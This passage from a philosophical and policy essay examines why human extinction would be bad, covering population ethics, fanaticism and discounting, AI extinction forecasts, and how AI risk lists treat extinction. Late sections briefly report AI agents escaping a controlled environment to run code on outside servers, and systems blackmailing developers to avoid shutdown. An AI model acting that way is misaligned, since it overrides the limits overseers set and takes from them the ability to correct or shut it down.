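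The rights reply may also be too broad, since it seems to imply that an enslaved couple with no hope of escape would wrong any child they had. Even if it works in the 2300 case, it doesn't cover the people who would have been born after 2300, for the reason Feinberg gives. Robert Elliot's version, on which we should try to ensure that rights violations don't occur, whoever the victims would be, doesn't cover them either, because a world without people has no rights violations.

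**Duties to types of people.** The phrase "the people of 2230" refers to different individuals depending on which policy we choose, but we can still compare them and conclude that depletion makes the people of 2230 worse off than the people of 2230 would otherwise have been. Partridge, in *The Future*, argues that we can deal with future generations only as a class because we can't know who will exist. Rahul Kumar, a contractualist, appeals instead to standpoints, the reasons that anyone in certain circumstances would typically have. Wolf, in *Do Future Persons Presently Have Alternate Possible Identities?*, goes further and denies that identity is as fine-grained as the problem assumes, arguing that the same child could have been born either healthy or with a genetic impairment.

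Parfit thought that comparing people who merely fit the same description left something unexplained. If the actual child is no worse off, no familiar moral principle explains why it matters that "the couple's child" is worse off. Extinction adds a further difficulty, because if humanity ends in 2300, "the people of 2350" doesn't refer to anybody, and a class without members can't be badly off. One could say that humanity itself loses something, but this is close to Schwartz's talk of societies, or to Frick's claim that humanity has final value, and it doesn't identify a loss to the people who would have lived.

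**Impersonal principles.** Many philosophers, including Parfit, concluded that the person-affecting principle must be false or at least incomplete. If an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone, depletion is easy to criticise, because it leads to less well-being. Impersonal principles differ, however, in what they imply about extinction:

- A *substitution principle* requires us to create better-off people in place of worse-off ones, one for one. It condemns depletion if the population is the same size either way, but gives no verdict on whether there should be people at all.
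- The *average view* ranks outcomes by average well-being, so adding future people makes the world better only if they raise the average. A future of very happy people could make it worse if those already counted were happier still.
- The *total view* counts every life that extinction would prevent.

So one can solve the non-identity problem without claiming that the absence of later generations is a loss. Condemning depletion doesn't by itself require that claim, but anyone who adopts the total view in order to condemn depletion must accept it, along with the repugnant conclusion.

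### The procreation asymmetry

In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer asks us to imagine a button that would create a man called Zeke, whose life would consist of 60 years of suffering and no happiness. Clearly we should not press it. If the button would instead create someone with 60 years of happiness, pressing it may seem nice, but few people think we would be obliged to.

The procreation asymmetry combines these judgments. It holds that we have a moral reason not to create a miserable life, but no moral reason to create a life just because it would be happy. Parents may still have other reasons to want a child, and so may a society that needs young workers.

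In *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, Narveson (1967) gave an early defence of the asymmetry while answering the objection that utilitarians must want as many happy children as possible. In one of his examples, a king announces that the happiness of his people, the Fervians, is about to increase greatly because a city of extremely happy Martians will join the country. The average will rise, but no existing Fervian will be any happier. Narveson thinks that someone who wants to increase happiness by having a happy baby makes the same mistake, since nobody else is happier as a direct result and the baby is not happier than it was before.

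This raises a problem, because a miserable baby is also no unhappier than it was before it existed. Suppose, Narveson answers, that we have a duty to relieve anyone who is suffering. We can comply either by relieving people or by there being nobody who suffers, but we break the duty only if some actual person suffers and we fail to help. A couple therefore break this duty if they have a miserable child whom they cannot help, but they break no duty by not having a happy child, because there is no child whom they have failed to make happy. Similarly, we must keep the promises we make, but we needn't make as many as possible.

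Narveson applies this to humanity as a whole at the end of the paper and concludes that a universe with people in it is not in itself morally better than one without. We may well prefer the populated universe, but he regards the size of the population as "purely a matter of taste", apart from its effects on the people in it.

The analogy with promises illustrates the asymmetry better than it supports it. In *Problems of Population Theory* (1981), the American philosopher Jeff McMahan points out that the analogy fails for anyone who thinks creating happy people has value, since we see no comparable value in making extra promises. In *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'*, Frick (2014) develops an idea similar to the promise analogy more fully, arguing that our reasons to give people well-being are conditional on their existence, so they give us no reason to create people who would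 enjoy it.

### McMahan and Roberts on extinction

In *Asymmetries in the Morality of Causing People to Exist*, McMahan considers the usual asymmetry ad hoc because it treats the good and bad parts of a life as having value in different ways, and finds it more plausible that harming differs morally from benefiting. But that supports only a weaker asymmetry, on which we have a reason to create happy people, though not as strong as our reason to avoid creating miserable ones. *The Sequence Argument Against the Procreation Asymmetry* (2024) rejects the asymmetry altogether and argues that it is good to create happy people.

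In 2024, McMahan used this reasoning to explain why extinction would be the worst of all practically possible outcomes. Roberts's *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?* (2025) examines the explanation through an example from the philosopher Jonathan Glover, in which a pill makes everyone alive better off but permanently infertile. Roberts gives each existing person a welfare of 8 without the pill and 10 with it. McMahan reasons that if taking the pill still makes things worse, it must be because of the people who could have had good lives but now will never exist.

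Roberts agrees with McMahan that merely possible people matter for their own sakes and that existing happily benefits them. She also accepts that a happy person who never exists suffers a loss, but denies that McMahan has shown that this loss counts morally. On her "loss distinction thesis", a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists in that outcome. A miserable child's loss therefore counts against the world in which the child exists and suffers, while a happy child's loss doesn't count against the world in which that child never exists.

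This is a good reply to the charge that the asymmetry is inconsistent, because Roberts gives happy and miserable children the same moral status and applies the same rule to both. The reply doesn't show that the rule is correct, though, and Roberts claims only that McMahan can't assume it is false.

McMahan's best counterexample is a distant planet that we could populate. Very many people there would have good lives, and a much smaller number would have lives worse than no life at all. If the good lives count for nothing, it seems we must leave the planet empty. Roberts replies that we may settle it, because each possible person's high chance of a good life makes the gamble acceptable for them. A parent may take a similar gamble for an existing child. However, Roberts still ranks the populated planet as a worse outcome than the empty one, because some people there would be miserable. If we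 judged the Earth's future in the same way, a peaceful end would be a better outcome than survival, even though we would be permitted to survive.

### Does the asymmetry favour extinction?

Some critics think that the asymmetry does make extinction desirable. Any long future will include some miserable people, and if happy lives can't compensate for them, it seems best to have no future. Mogensen argues that this does not follow, using an example like this one:

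| Outcome | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | – | – |
| B | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 5 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose outcome B adds two people, Cara and Ben, to outcome A, and both have lives worth living. If adding such people is neutral, A is not better than B. Outcome C has the same people as B, but Cara's welfare is 4 higher and Ben's is 2 lower, which makes his life a bad one. C is plausibly better than B, because Cara gains more than Ben loses. A therefore can't be better than C, since it would then also be better than B. So adding a mixture of good and bad lives need not make the world worse.

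Broome objects to "greedy" neutrality, on which adding people is neither good nor bad in itself but can cancel out bad things that come with it. Mogensen shows that it can cancel out good things too. Suppose Ann could live alone with a welfare of 5, or have 6 in a world where Ben also lives and has 1. Giving them 5 each would be better than the unequal 6 and 1, but no better than Ann alone with 5, because it only adds Ben. So the world with 6 and 1 is no better than Ann alone, although Ann gains from it. In the same way, the neutral addition of billions of future people might cancel out whatever other value humanity's survival has. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to combine the asymmetry with a separate reason, such as Frick's, for thinking extinction bad.

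### What depends on the asymmetry

If we have no reason to create happy people, the welfare at stake in extinction is mostly that of its victims, so a disaster that kills 99% of people is nearly as bad as one that kills everyone. The smaller disaster may even be worse if the survivors' descendants have lives not worth living, because under the asymmetry each of those lives makes the future worse, while the absence of happy lives does not. People who accept the asymmetry therefore have reason to worry more about some permanent dystopias than about extinction.

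If we have even a weak reason to create happy people, preventing extinction may again be the top priority because there could be so many future lives. On Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives, reducing the risk of extinction adds about 1.2 million future lives for every living person it saves. If each future life counted a thousandth as much as saving a living person, the future lives would together count about 1,200 times as much as the living, or about 12 times as much on the restricted estimate. But if the risk of extinction stayed at 20% per century, as in one version of Thorstad's model, the future lives would add less than 1% to the total at that weight.

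Roberts quotes a dilemma from McMahan. If the reason to create a happy person is weak, the reason to prevent extinction is weaker than many believe. If it is strong, people have a duty to have children far more often than most of us would accept. Adding up the reasons partly resolves the dilemma, because a reason too weak to oblige any particular couple to have a child might still be enormous when multiplied by 10¹⁶ people.

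Roberts thinks this solution has an unacceptable implication. If enough weak reasons can outweigh a strong one, then mistreating a child could be permissible if it led to enough additional happy children. She says no number would be enough. A longtermist can reply that we must not mistreat children whatever the benefits, and that the numbers matter only when we choose between good causes. But a government with a fixed budget has to choose between good causes, so many weak reasons added together could still require the extreme sacrifices that Shulman and Thornley expect voters to reject.

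## How probable extinction must be before each view counts it

A government may have to decide whether to allow something that has some chance of killing everyone, so the rights, justice and welfare views all need a way to deal with probability. Suppose a government knows how likely a virus laboratory is to cause human extinction within the next ten years, and that the probability is 10%, 0.1% or one in a billion.

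### Foreseeability, fairness and expected value

Under human rights law, a state must take reasonable measures against reasonably foreseeable threats to life. The courts that developed this test set no numerical threshold, but safety regulators do. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year as the most that an industry should normally impose on the public, and one in a million as broadly acceptable. A 10% risk of extinction over ten years is about 1% a year for each person, or 100 times the limit. Over the same period, a 0.1% risk is about at the limit, and a one in a billion risk is about a millionth of it.

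These figures don't bind a human rights court, but they suggest what it might consider reasonable. At a 10% chance of extinction, it is hard to see how a state could justify letting the work continue. At 0.1%, the state would probably have to license and supervise the laboratory, though perhaps not close it, as with other hazardous activities. At one in a billion, doing nothing would hardly be a breach, because no state can act against every threat that remote.

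A court would also ask how the probability was estimated. If engineers calculated a 0.1% risk from known rates of equipment failure, the state could foresee the danger more clearly than if one scientist guessed 10%.

On the justice view, whether a risk is acceptable depends on who benefits as well as on the probability. One rough test is whether each person gains enough to make up for the danger. At $7 million per life, the lower of the values US officials use, a 0.1% risk would require a benefit worth $7,000 to each person, and a one-in-a-billion risk would require less than a cent. A laboratory might provide $7,000 of benefit to each person if it produced vaccines for everyone, but not if it only enriched its investors. A 10% risk would require $700,000 each, and even that is too low, because the $7 million comes from what people pay to avoid small risks, and few people would accept a one-in-ten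 chance of death for $700,000.

Contractualists disagree about very small risks. A chemical that gives each of 8.2 billion people a separate one-in-a-billion chance of dying will kill about eight of them. The laboratory's risk of extinction gives each person the same chance of dying, but almost certainly nobody will die. Contractualists who look at each person's prospects beforehand treat the two cases alike. Those who look at the complaints people will have afterwards object more to the chemical, so for them a tiny risk of extinction may matter less than an equal risk that falls on people separately.

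On the welfare view, the natural method is to multiply the probability of extinction by the number of lives at stake. Removing a one-in-a-billion risk saves about eight living people in expectation. If malaria nets save a life for $4,000, this does as much good as spending about $33,000 on nets. But if extinction would also prevent Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives, removing the same risk saves ten million lives in expectation, and spending anything up to $40 billion on it would do more good than spending the same amount on nets.

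| | 10% | 0.1% | One in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights view | The state must act, even at great cost | The state must probably license and supervise the work | Probably no duty |
| Justice view | Unfair on almost any division of the benefits | Unfair if a few people take the benefits | No serious complaint |
| Welfare view, people now alive | 820 million expected deaths | 8.2 million | About 8 |
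| Welfare view, 10¹⁶ future lives | 10¹⁵ lives lost in expectation | 10¹³ | 10 million |

### Fanaticism

Someone who includes future lives in the sum can never dismiss a probability as too low, because a larger estimate of the number of future lives can always offset a smaller chance. If digital minds might spread through the Milky Way, 10⁴⁵ lives could be at stake. A scheme with a one in 10³⁰ chance of securing them would be worth 10¹⁵ lives, about 120,000 times the number of people now alive. An official who reasoned this way would have to fund whichever proposal had the largest promised benefit, however absurd.

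Philosophers call this preference for long shots fanaticism. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* compares a guaranteed modest amount of moral value with a tiny probability of an arbitrarily large amount. The fanatic holds that, however good the guarantee, some long shot is better. *Introduction to expected value fanaticism* describes a potion that will almost certainly kill you but has a one-in-a-billion chance of giving you a happy life of a trillion years. Drinking it would give you an expected lifespan of 1,000 years, yet hardly anyone would drink it.

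A scheme that could save the galaxy's future could presumably also ruin it, but the two chances would have to be almost exactly equal to cancel out. If the chance of success were one in 10³⁰ and the chance of ruin only 0.1% smaller, the difference would still be worth 10¹² lives.

Another reply is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off, such as one in a million. Wilkinson's objection, which the Global Priorities Institute summarises, uses a chain of gambles. A 99% chance of saving a million lives seems better than saving one life for certain, and a 98% chance of saving a trillion seems better still. If each step multiplies the lives by a million and cuts the probability by a hundredth of its value, the chance falls to one in a billion after about 2,060 steps. If every step is an improvement, this last gamble is better than saving one life for certain. Anyone who rejects that conclusion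 has to claim that, at some step, no gain, however large, can make up for a very slightly lower probability.

Whether a risk falls below a cut-off also depends on how we group risks. If 10,000 laboratories each have a one-in-ten-million chance of causing extinction, a government that ignores anything below one in a million will ignore all of them, although together they pose a risk of about 0.1%. Similarly, a 0.1% risk spread evenly over ten years is only about one in 88 million in any given hour. Lawyers and contractualists who dismiss remote risks face the same problem and need to explain why they assess one laboratory at a time.

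Another way to avoid fanaticism is to put an upper limit on the value of an outcome, so that each additional trillion lives adds less than the previous trillion. This blocks the 10⁴⁵ calculation without a probability cut-off. But the value of saving people now would then depend on how much well-being the world already contains, including well-being in the distant past, which seems absurd. Wilkinson points out that our choices could depend on events in ancient Egypt, because a happier ancient Egypt would bring us closer to the limit.

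Wilkinson thinks these consequences of rejecting fanaticism are worse than fanaticism itself. The arguments show that fanaticism is harder to reject than it looks, but they don't compel anyone to accept it. A person can be more confident that drinking the potion is foolish than that every gamble in a chain of 2,060 is better than the one before.

Longtermists often reply that they don't need fanaticism because the risk of extinction is not tiny, but this is only partly true, since a decision should depend on how much it can change the risk. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious assumptions about AI, $1 billion of spending lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in 100,000, so a $100 donation lowers it by one in a trillion. The donor is therefore relying on a tiny probability even if the overall risk is 10%, while a government that could lower the risk by a whole percentage point would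 not be.

### Discounting

Discounting future well-being would also shrink the vast numbers, but most moral philosophers deny that well-being matters less merely because it comes later. Someone in 1601 who discounted well-being at 5% a year would have valued one neighbour's as much as that of a billion people alive today. The philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey called discounting for time alone "ethically indefensible" in 1928.

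A later benefit should get less weight if it may never arrive. Suppose humanity has a probability *h* of dying out each year. The chance that anyone is alive to benefit after *t* years is then (1 − *h*)ᵗ, and we should multiply the benefit by it. In his 2006 review of the economics of climate change, the British economist Nicholas Stern used a rate of 0.1% a year for this reason. At that rate, well-being a thousand years from now gets 37% of the weight of well-being today. The formula is the same as for ordinary discounting, but the people who live then matter as much as we do, if they exist.

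This kind of discounting does not give a fixed reason to neglect extinction, because reducing the risk of extinction also lowers the discount rate. Permanently halving the risk from 0.1% to 0.05% a year raises humanity's expected survival from about 1,000 to 2,000 years, though a cut that lasts only one century achieves much less, as in Thorstad's model.

Uncertainty about the annual risk of extinction makes the distant future count for more than one might expect. Suppose the annual risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%. Humanity's chance of surviving a thousand years is almost zero in the first case and 90% in the second, which averages to 45%. Using the average annual risk of about 0.5% instead would wrongly give a 0.6% chance. So a person who rejects discounting for mere distance in time, but allows for uncertainty about the risk, can still end up counting very large numbers of future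 lives.

### Forecasts of extinction from AI

These disagreements would matter less in practice if everyone knew that the risk was high. For AI, the evidence is mostly people's judgments. Scribner (2026) notes in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that there is no scientific way to determine the odds.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, was the first large comparison of experts with skilled forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes its participants as experts on relevant subjects and "superforecasters", who had a record of accurate short-term predictions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the median estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100: 0.38% among 88 superforecasters, 3% among AI experts and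 4.75% among 15 specialists in existential risk.

It is hard to know which group to trust. The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were settled within a few years, and no one has a record of predicting extinctions. The experts knew more about AI, but some may have chosen their field because they were already worried. Discussion between the two sides has not clearly settled the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later project with 22 people who disagreed about the risk. The worried participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

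In October 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They asked 1,321 of them how likely it was that advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no time limit. The median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures. Another 655 answered the same question about the next 100 years, again with a median of 5%. A further 661 estimated the chance of the same outcome resulting specifically from humans' inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. One cause of a catastrophe can't be more likely than all causes together, so the wording probably affected the answers.

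Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports criticism that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence. Researchers at University College London instead asked over 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most about AI, and the answers did not centre on existential threats, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* The two findings are compatible. Someone can think that AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity and still name misinformation first, because it is already happening.

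AI has advanced enormously since 2023, and newer estimates are generally higher, though few cover extinction alone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which experts estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. If AI progress is slow, the median estimate is 2% by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans by 2030, the median estimate is 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. Most people could survive such a catastrophe, so the chance of extinction should be lower.

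| Who answered | Outcome | Time limit | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | – |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 3% | – |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None | 5% | 16.2% |
| 89 people at a Harvard book event, March 2026 | The same, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded | None | 50% before, 70% after | 50.5% before, 56.9% after |
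| AI experts, May–June 2026 | More than 10% of people die | 2100 | 2% or 10%, depending on AI progress | – |
| 241 language models, November 2026 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None | 10% | 10.2% |

The Harvard figures come from Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. The audience had chosen to hear Soares talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so their answers are weak evidence of what other people think. The language models' answers are not independent evidence either. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, thinks they probably reflect the models' training data, including published surveys of experts.

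Some people who build AI give higher figures. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that an Anthropic safety researcher put the probability at over 10% within ten years. Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50%, with no time limit. It also cites Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly said 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 and accused leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives", which is essentially the justice view's complaint about imposed risk.

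These numbers don't all measure the same thing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) counts a permanent totalitarian regime as an existential risk, so someone who expects such a regime could report a high chance of "doom" while thinking extinction is unlikely. A forecast that assumes no regulation also doesn't estimate how likely extinction is if governments act on the warning.

### Where the views agree

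If the probability of extinction within a few decades is several per cent, all three views give good reason to treat prevention as urgent. At 5%, the expected number of deaths among people now alive is 410 million, so the case for prevention does not depend on future lives. The risk to each person is also far above what regulators normally allow. A court might still question the evidence, but a government that had received warnings of this risk from leading researchers could not easily call the threat unforeseeable.

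Even the sceptics' figures are far above one in a billion. The superforecasters' 0.38%, spread over the 78 years to 2100, is about 1 in 20,000 a year. That is half the British limit but around 50 times the level the regulator considers broadly acceptable. People who accept that figure can reasonably support inspections and safety research while opposing a halt to AI development.

Agreeing that a risk is too high also doesn't settle what to do about it. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a 2026 survey of national security professionals, found that 61% thought the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe had reached or passed the threshold they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. Their governments may still fear that a rival will take the lead if they stop.

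At very small probabilities, only a welfare view that includes future people and has no cut-off still gives extinction priority. For example, before a new particle collider opened near New York, some people feared in 1999 that it might destroy the Earth. One team calculated that the chance over ten years was below about one in 50 million. With six billion people then alive, a risk at that upper limit meant 120 expected deaths, which a government might accept for the sake of important research. Including 10¹⁶ future lives raises the expected loss to 200 million lives, which makes switching the machine on very hard to justify.

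## AI risk lists that lead with extinction and lists that omit it

People who list AI risks rarely multiply probabilities by numbers of lives. They write for a particular audience, such as ministers, company lawyers or safety engineers, and may leave a risk out for any of several reasons. If the disagreement about harm matters in practice, it should help explain why some lists lead with extinction and others omit it.

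### Calls that lead with extinction

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the best-known list that leads with extinction, a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In a short preface, the Center explained that people can find it difficult to raise the most severe risks of advanced AI, and that it wanted to open up discussion and show how many experts took those risks seriously.

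DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* pointed out that the signatories did not explain how AI might cause extinction, how to prevent it or who should be responsible.

The statement also does not mention future generations or give any reason why extinction would be bad. The two dangers it uses for comparison, pandemics and nuclear war, both kill living people. A longtermist could sign it because of the lives that might follow ours, and a human rights lawyer because of the eight billion people who have a right to life now. So the statement's focus on extinction is not evidence that its signatories accept longtermism, although some of them do.

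A few weeks later, Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, all connected with the Center, published *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). The paper sorts the risks into malicious use, competitive races, organisational accidents and rogue AIs. These categories describe how a catastrophe could come about, and extinction is a possible outcome of any of them, so it is not listed as a separate category.

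Later public calls have tended to give extinction less prominence. In September 2025 scientists and public figures asked governments to agree on "red lines" that AI must not cross, and to have them in place by the end of 2026. The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025) quotes the dangers they named, including engineered pandemics, disinformation, mass unemployment and "systematic human rights violations". They warned that humans might find it increasingly hard to keep meaningful control, but did not mention extinction.

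A month later the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against large-scale technological risks, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. The statement's preface lists concerns about economic obsolescence, disempowerment, lost freedoms, civil liberties, dignity and national security, and ends with possible human extinction. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) calls for keeping humans in charge of AI. The Future of Life Institute and Pause AI endorsed it, as did the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. A coalition this broad probably finds it easier to agree on human control than on the likelihood of extinction.

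Extinction became central to the AI debate again in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Daily Sabah's *From hallucinations to wiping out humanity* (2026) reports that the heads of leading American AI companies called for a slowdown the following weekend.

### Lists organised by rights

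In November 2023 the UN human rights office published a taxonomy of the human rights risks connected to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. It came from the office's B-Tech project, which helps technology companies apply the UN's voluntary principles on business and human rights. The entries are ten rights or groups of rights:

- freedom from physical and psychological harm
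- equality before the law and protection against discrimination
- privacy
- property
- freedom of thought, religion, conscience and opinion
- freedom of expression and access to information
- participation in public affairs
- work
- the rights of the child
- culture, art and science

For each right, the office explains how generative AI might threaten it and gives examples, none of which is extinction. It largely limited itself to harms that people had already observed or that seemed likely soon.

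Arranging risks by right also makes extinction less conspicuous. If a chatbot had helped someone engineer the virus of 2040, the deaths would come under freedom from physical and psychological harm, in the same entry as the distress of a woman whose face someone had put into a fake pornographic video. Extinction would violate a right on the list, but the list would not show that it would violate that right for everyone at once.

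The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 European states that promotes human rights, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law consists mainly of duties for governments on matters such as dignity, transparency, equality, privacy and reliability. The treaty does not mention extinction or existential risk, but governments must take account of how severe and how probable an AI system's effects are, and consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. These provisions would allow a government to treat extinction as the gravest case.

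The treaty's exemptions are a bigger obstacle. It does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Many of the scenarios that worry people involve a military system or an unreleased model, though the testing exception may bring some unreleased models back under the treaty. *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity'* (Katanich 2026) describes an incident that came to light in July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a supposedly controlled environment. They ran code on dozens of servers belonging to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI software, and gained full access to one. A test that can end this way plausibly falls within the exception.

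Amnesty International's *Violations in the Shell* (2026) is narrower than either. It assesses generative AI products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek against the rights to privacy, equality, freedom of expression and freedom of thought, concentrating on how companies collect and process training data. The executive summary does not mention extinction, and no chapter is about it.

Amnesty does not mention extinction, though it treats the harms of AI as serious. It concludes that systems built on unlawful web scraping are fundamentally incompatible with human rights law and calls on governments to prohibit them. This ban would be drastic, since by Amnesty's account it would cover many of the best-known systems. Amnesty also leaves out facial recognition and predictive policing, which it has campaigned against for years, because it has covered them in other publications. The omission of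 extinction therefore reveals little about what Amnesty believes.

### Lists that include loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired, lies between these two groups. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 governments and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. Its purpose is to give policymakers a shared account of the evidence, without recommending policies. The experts discuss eight risks from general-purpose AI:

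- **Malicious use:** crime using AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
- **Malfunctions:** unreliable systems and loss of control.
- **Wider effects on society:** changes to the labour market and threats to human autonomy.

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. Extinction is not one of the eight risks, but it is mentioned under loss of control as the most severe outcome that some experts take seriously. Others consider loss of control implausible.

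Companies can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Independent experts drafted the code, and its chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models. Companies that sign must assess four systemic risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and connects it with deception, self-replication and power-seeking. Extinction is not one of the four risks, but preventing all four would block most of the ways people think AI could cause it.

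The Act defines systemic risk partly by "reasonably foreseeable" negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This foreseeability standard is close to the test that decides when a state must protect the right to life. European lawmakers therefore put loss of control and human rights within the same legal concept.

| List | Who wrote it and why | What it lists | Place of extinction |
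|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety statement, 2023 | A non-profit, to open up discussion | One risk and two comparisons | The subject of the sentence |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | A campaign group, to win a ban | Concerns about superintelligence | Last of several concerns |
| Red lines call, 2025 | Scientists and public figures, to win an international agreement | Dangers from advanced AI | None |
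| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Experts, to inform governments | Eight emerging risks | A disputed result of loss of control |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Independent experts, to help companies comply with the law | Four systemic risks | None, but loss of control has an entry |
| UN taxonomy, 2023 | The UN human rights office, to guide companies and others | Ten rights or groups of rights | None |
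| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Governments, to bind states | Duties | None |
| Amnesty International, 2026 | A human rights organisation, to support campaigns and legal challenges | Breaches of four rights | No chapter |

### How often lists cover AI with its own goals

A handful of documents could mislead, because whoever chooses them can pick extreme cases. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database, is a broader sample. For its first edition in 2024, Peter Slattery and colleagues found 43 existing classifications of AI risk, extracted 777 risks from them and sorted these into 23 categories, including "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". The database has since grown to more than 1,700 risks from 74 classifications.

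In the first edition, 46% of the frameworks (about 20) covered AI pursuing its own goals, and 63% (about 27) covered unfair discrimination and misrepresentation. Each category accounted for about 8% of the individual risks, or roughly 62 entries. Slightly more than half of the frameworks therefore omitted AI pursuing its own goals, but those that included it covered it in more detail, with about three entries each, compared with a little over two for discrimination.

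The 46% overstates how many frameworks include extinction, because the category also contains much smaller failures, such as a system that scores well on a task without doing what its designers wanted. But a framework could discuss extinction by engineered virus under a different category, such as weapons. The repository measures interest in misaligned AI, which only partly overlaps with interest in extinction.

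MIT researchers have also used a language model to classify about 1,000 governance documents by the risks they cover. The documents come from an archive at Georgetown University that includes laws, proposed laws, standards and company commitments. Most of the archive is American, so the results can't be used to tell whether governments in regions such as Africa or Latin America give more or less attention to misaligned AI. Counting documents also gives a short state bill the same weight as the EU's AI Act. If fifty American states each pass a law on fake election videos, the share of documents about misaligned AI will fall even if concern about it hasn't changed.

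### Volker Türk's warning

Holding a rights view does not necessarily keep extinction off a list of AI risks. The UN's most senior human rights official, High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk, raised the subject on 7 September 2026 in his opening speech to the 63rd session of the Human Rights Council in Geneva. In the UN's recording, *HRC63* (Türk, 2026), he tells governments that he shares industry insiders' concern that advanced AI "could pose an existential risk to humanity".

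He cited both how AI systems had behaved and who was in charge of them. He considered a system too powerful if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to stop them turning it off. He also complained that "a handful of men" had almost unlimited power over AI, and that delay benefits only the technology companies, their owners and enablers. He asked for "cast-iron guarantees" of safety, independent verification, closer cooperation on security within the industry and an agreement on red lines. The campaigners' deadline for such an agreement was then less than four months away.

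It is unclear whether Türk meant extinction by "existential". Farge reports in *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’* that Türk did not elaborate on the risks. A spokeswoman for his office said that failures of powerful AI systems could disrupt critical infrastructure and democratic institutions. Either could be disastrous, but humanity would survive both. Governments used the word just as loosely in the 2024 Pact for the Future.

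A week later he expanded on this in an open letter to governments and AI companies. According to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026), he wrote that AI safety should protect people, communities, institutions and future generations, as well as ensure that AI doesn't destroy humanity. This suggests that he did have humanity's destruction in mind, along with much else. He also described "greater existential risks to every aspect of our lives", which is wider than extinction.

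Most of his argument is familiar from human rights law. He named the rights to life, food, privacy, health and security as under threat. He thought the few states with leading AI companies have a particular obligation to make those companies act responsibly, and he wanted these states to require companies to report serious incidents and to examine their effects on human rights. This closely resembles the positive obligation that Druzin and colleagues derived from the right to life. He thought human rights should be the main standard for judging both the risks of AI and how governments deal with them.

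Türk also complained about unfairness, writing that no company should be able to decide by itself "which risks the world must accept". He added that the generation now entering adulthood will inherit the consequences of decisions in which it has no say. These people are already alive, so his complaint doesn't depend on any claim about the unborn.

The letter mentions future generations elsewhere. The New Indian Express' *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026) quotes a warning of irreversible change affecting "not just us but generations of humanity to come". A longtermist might write the same sentence, but later generations must exist to be affected by a change, and Türk did not argue that extinction would be worse than other disasters because it would prevent them from existing.

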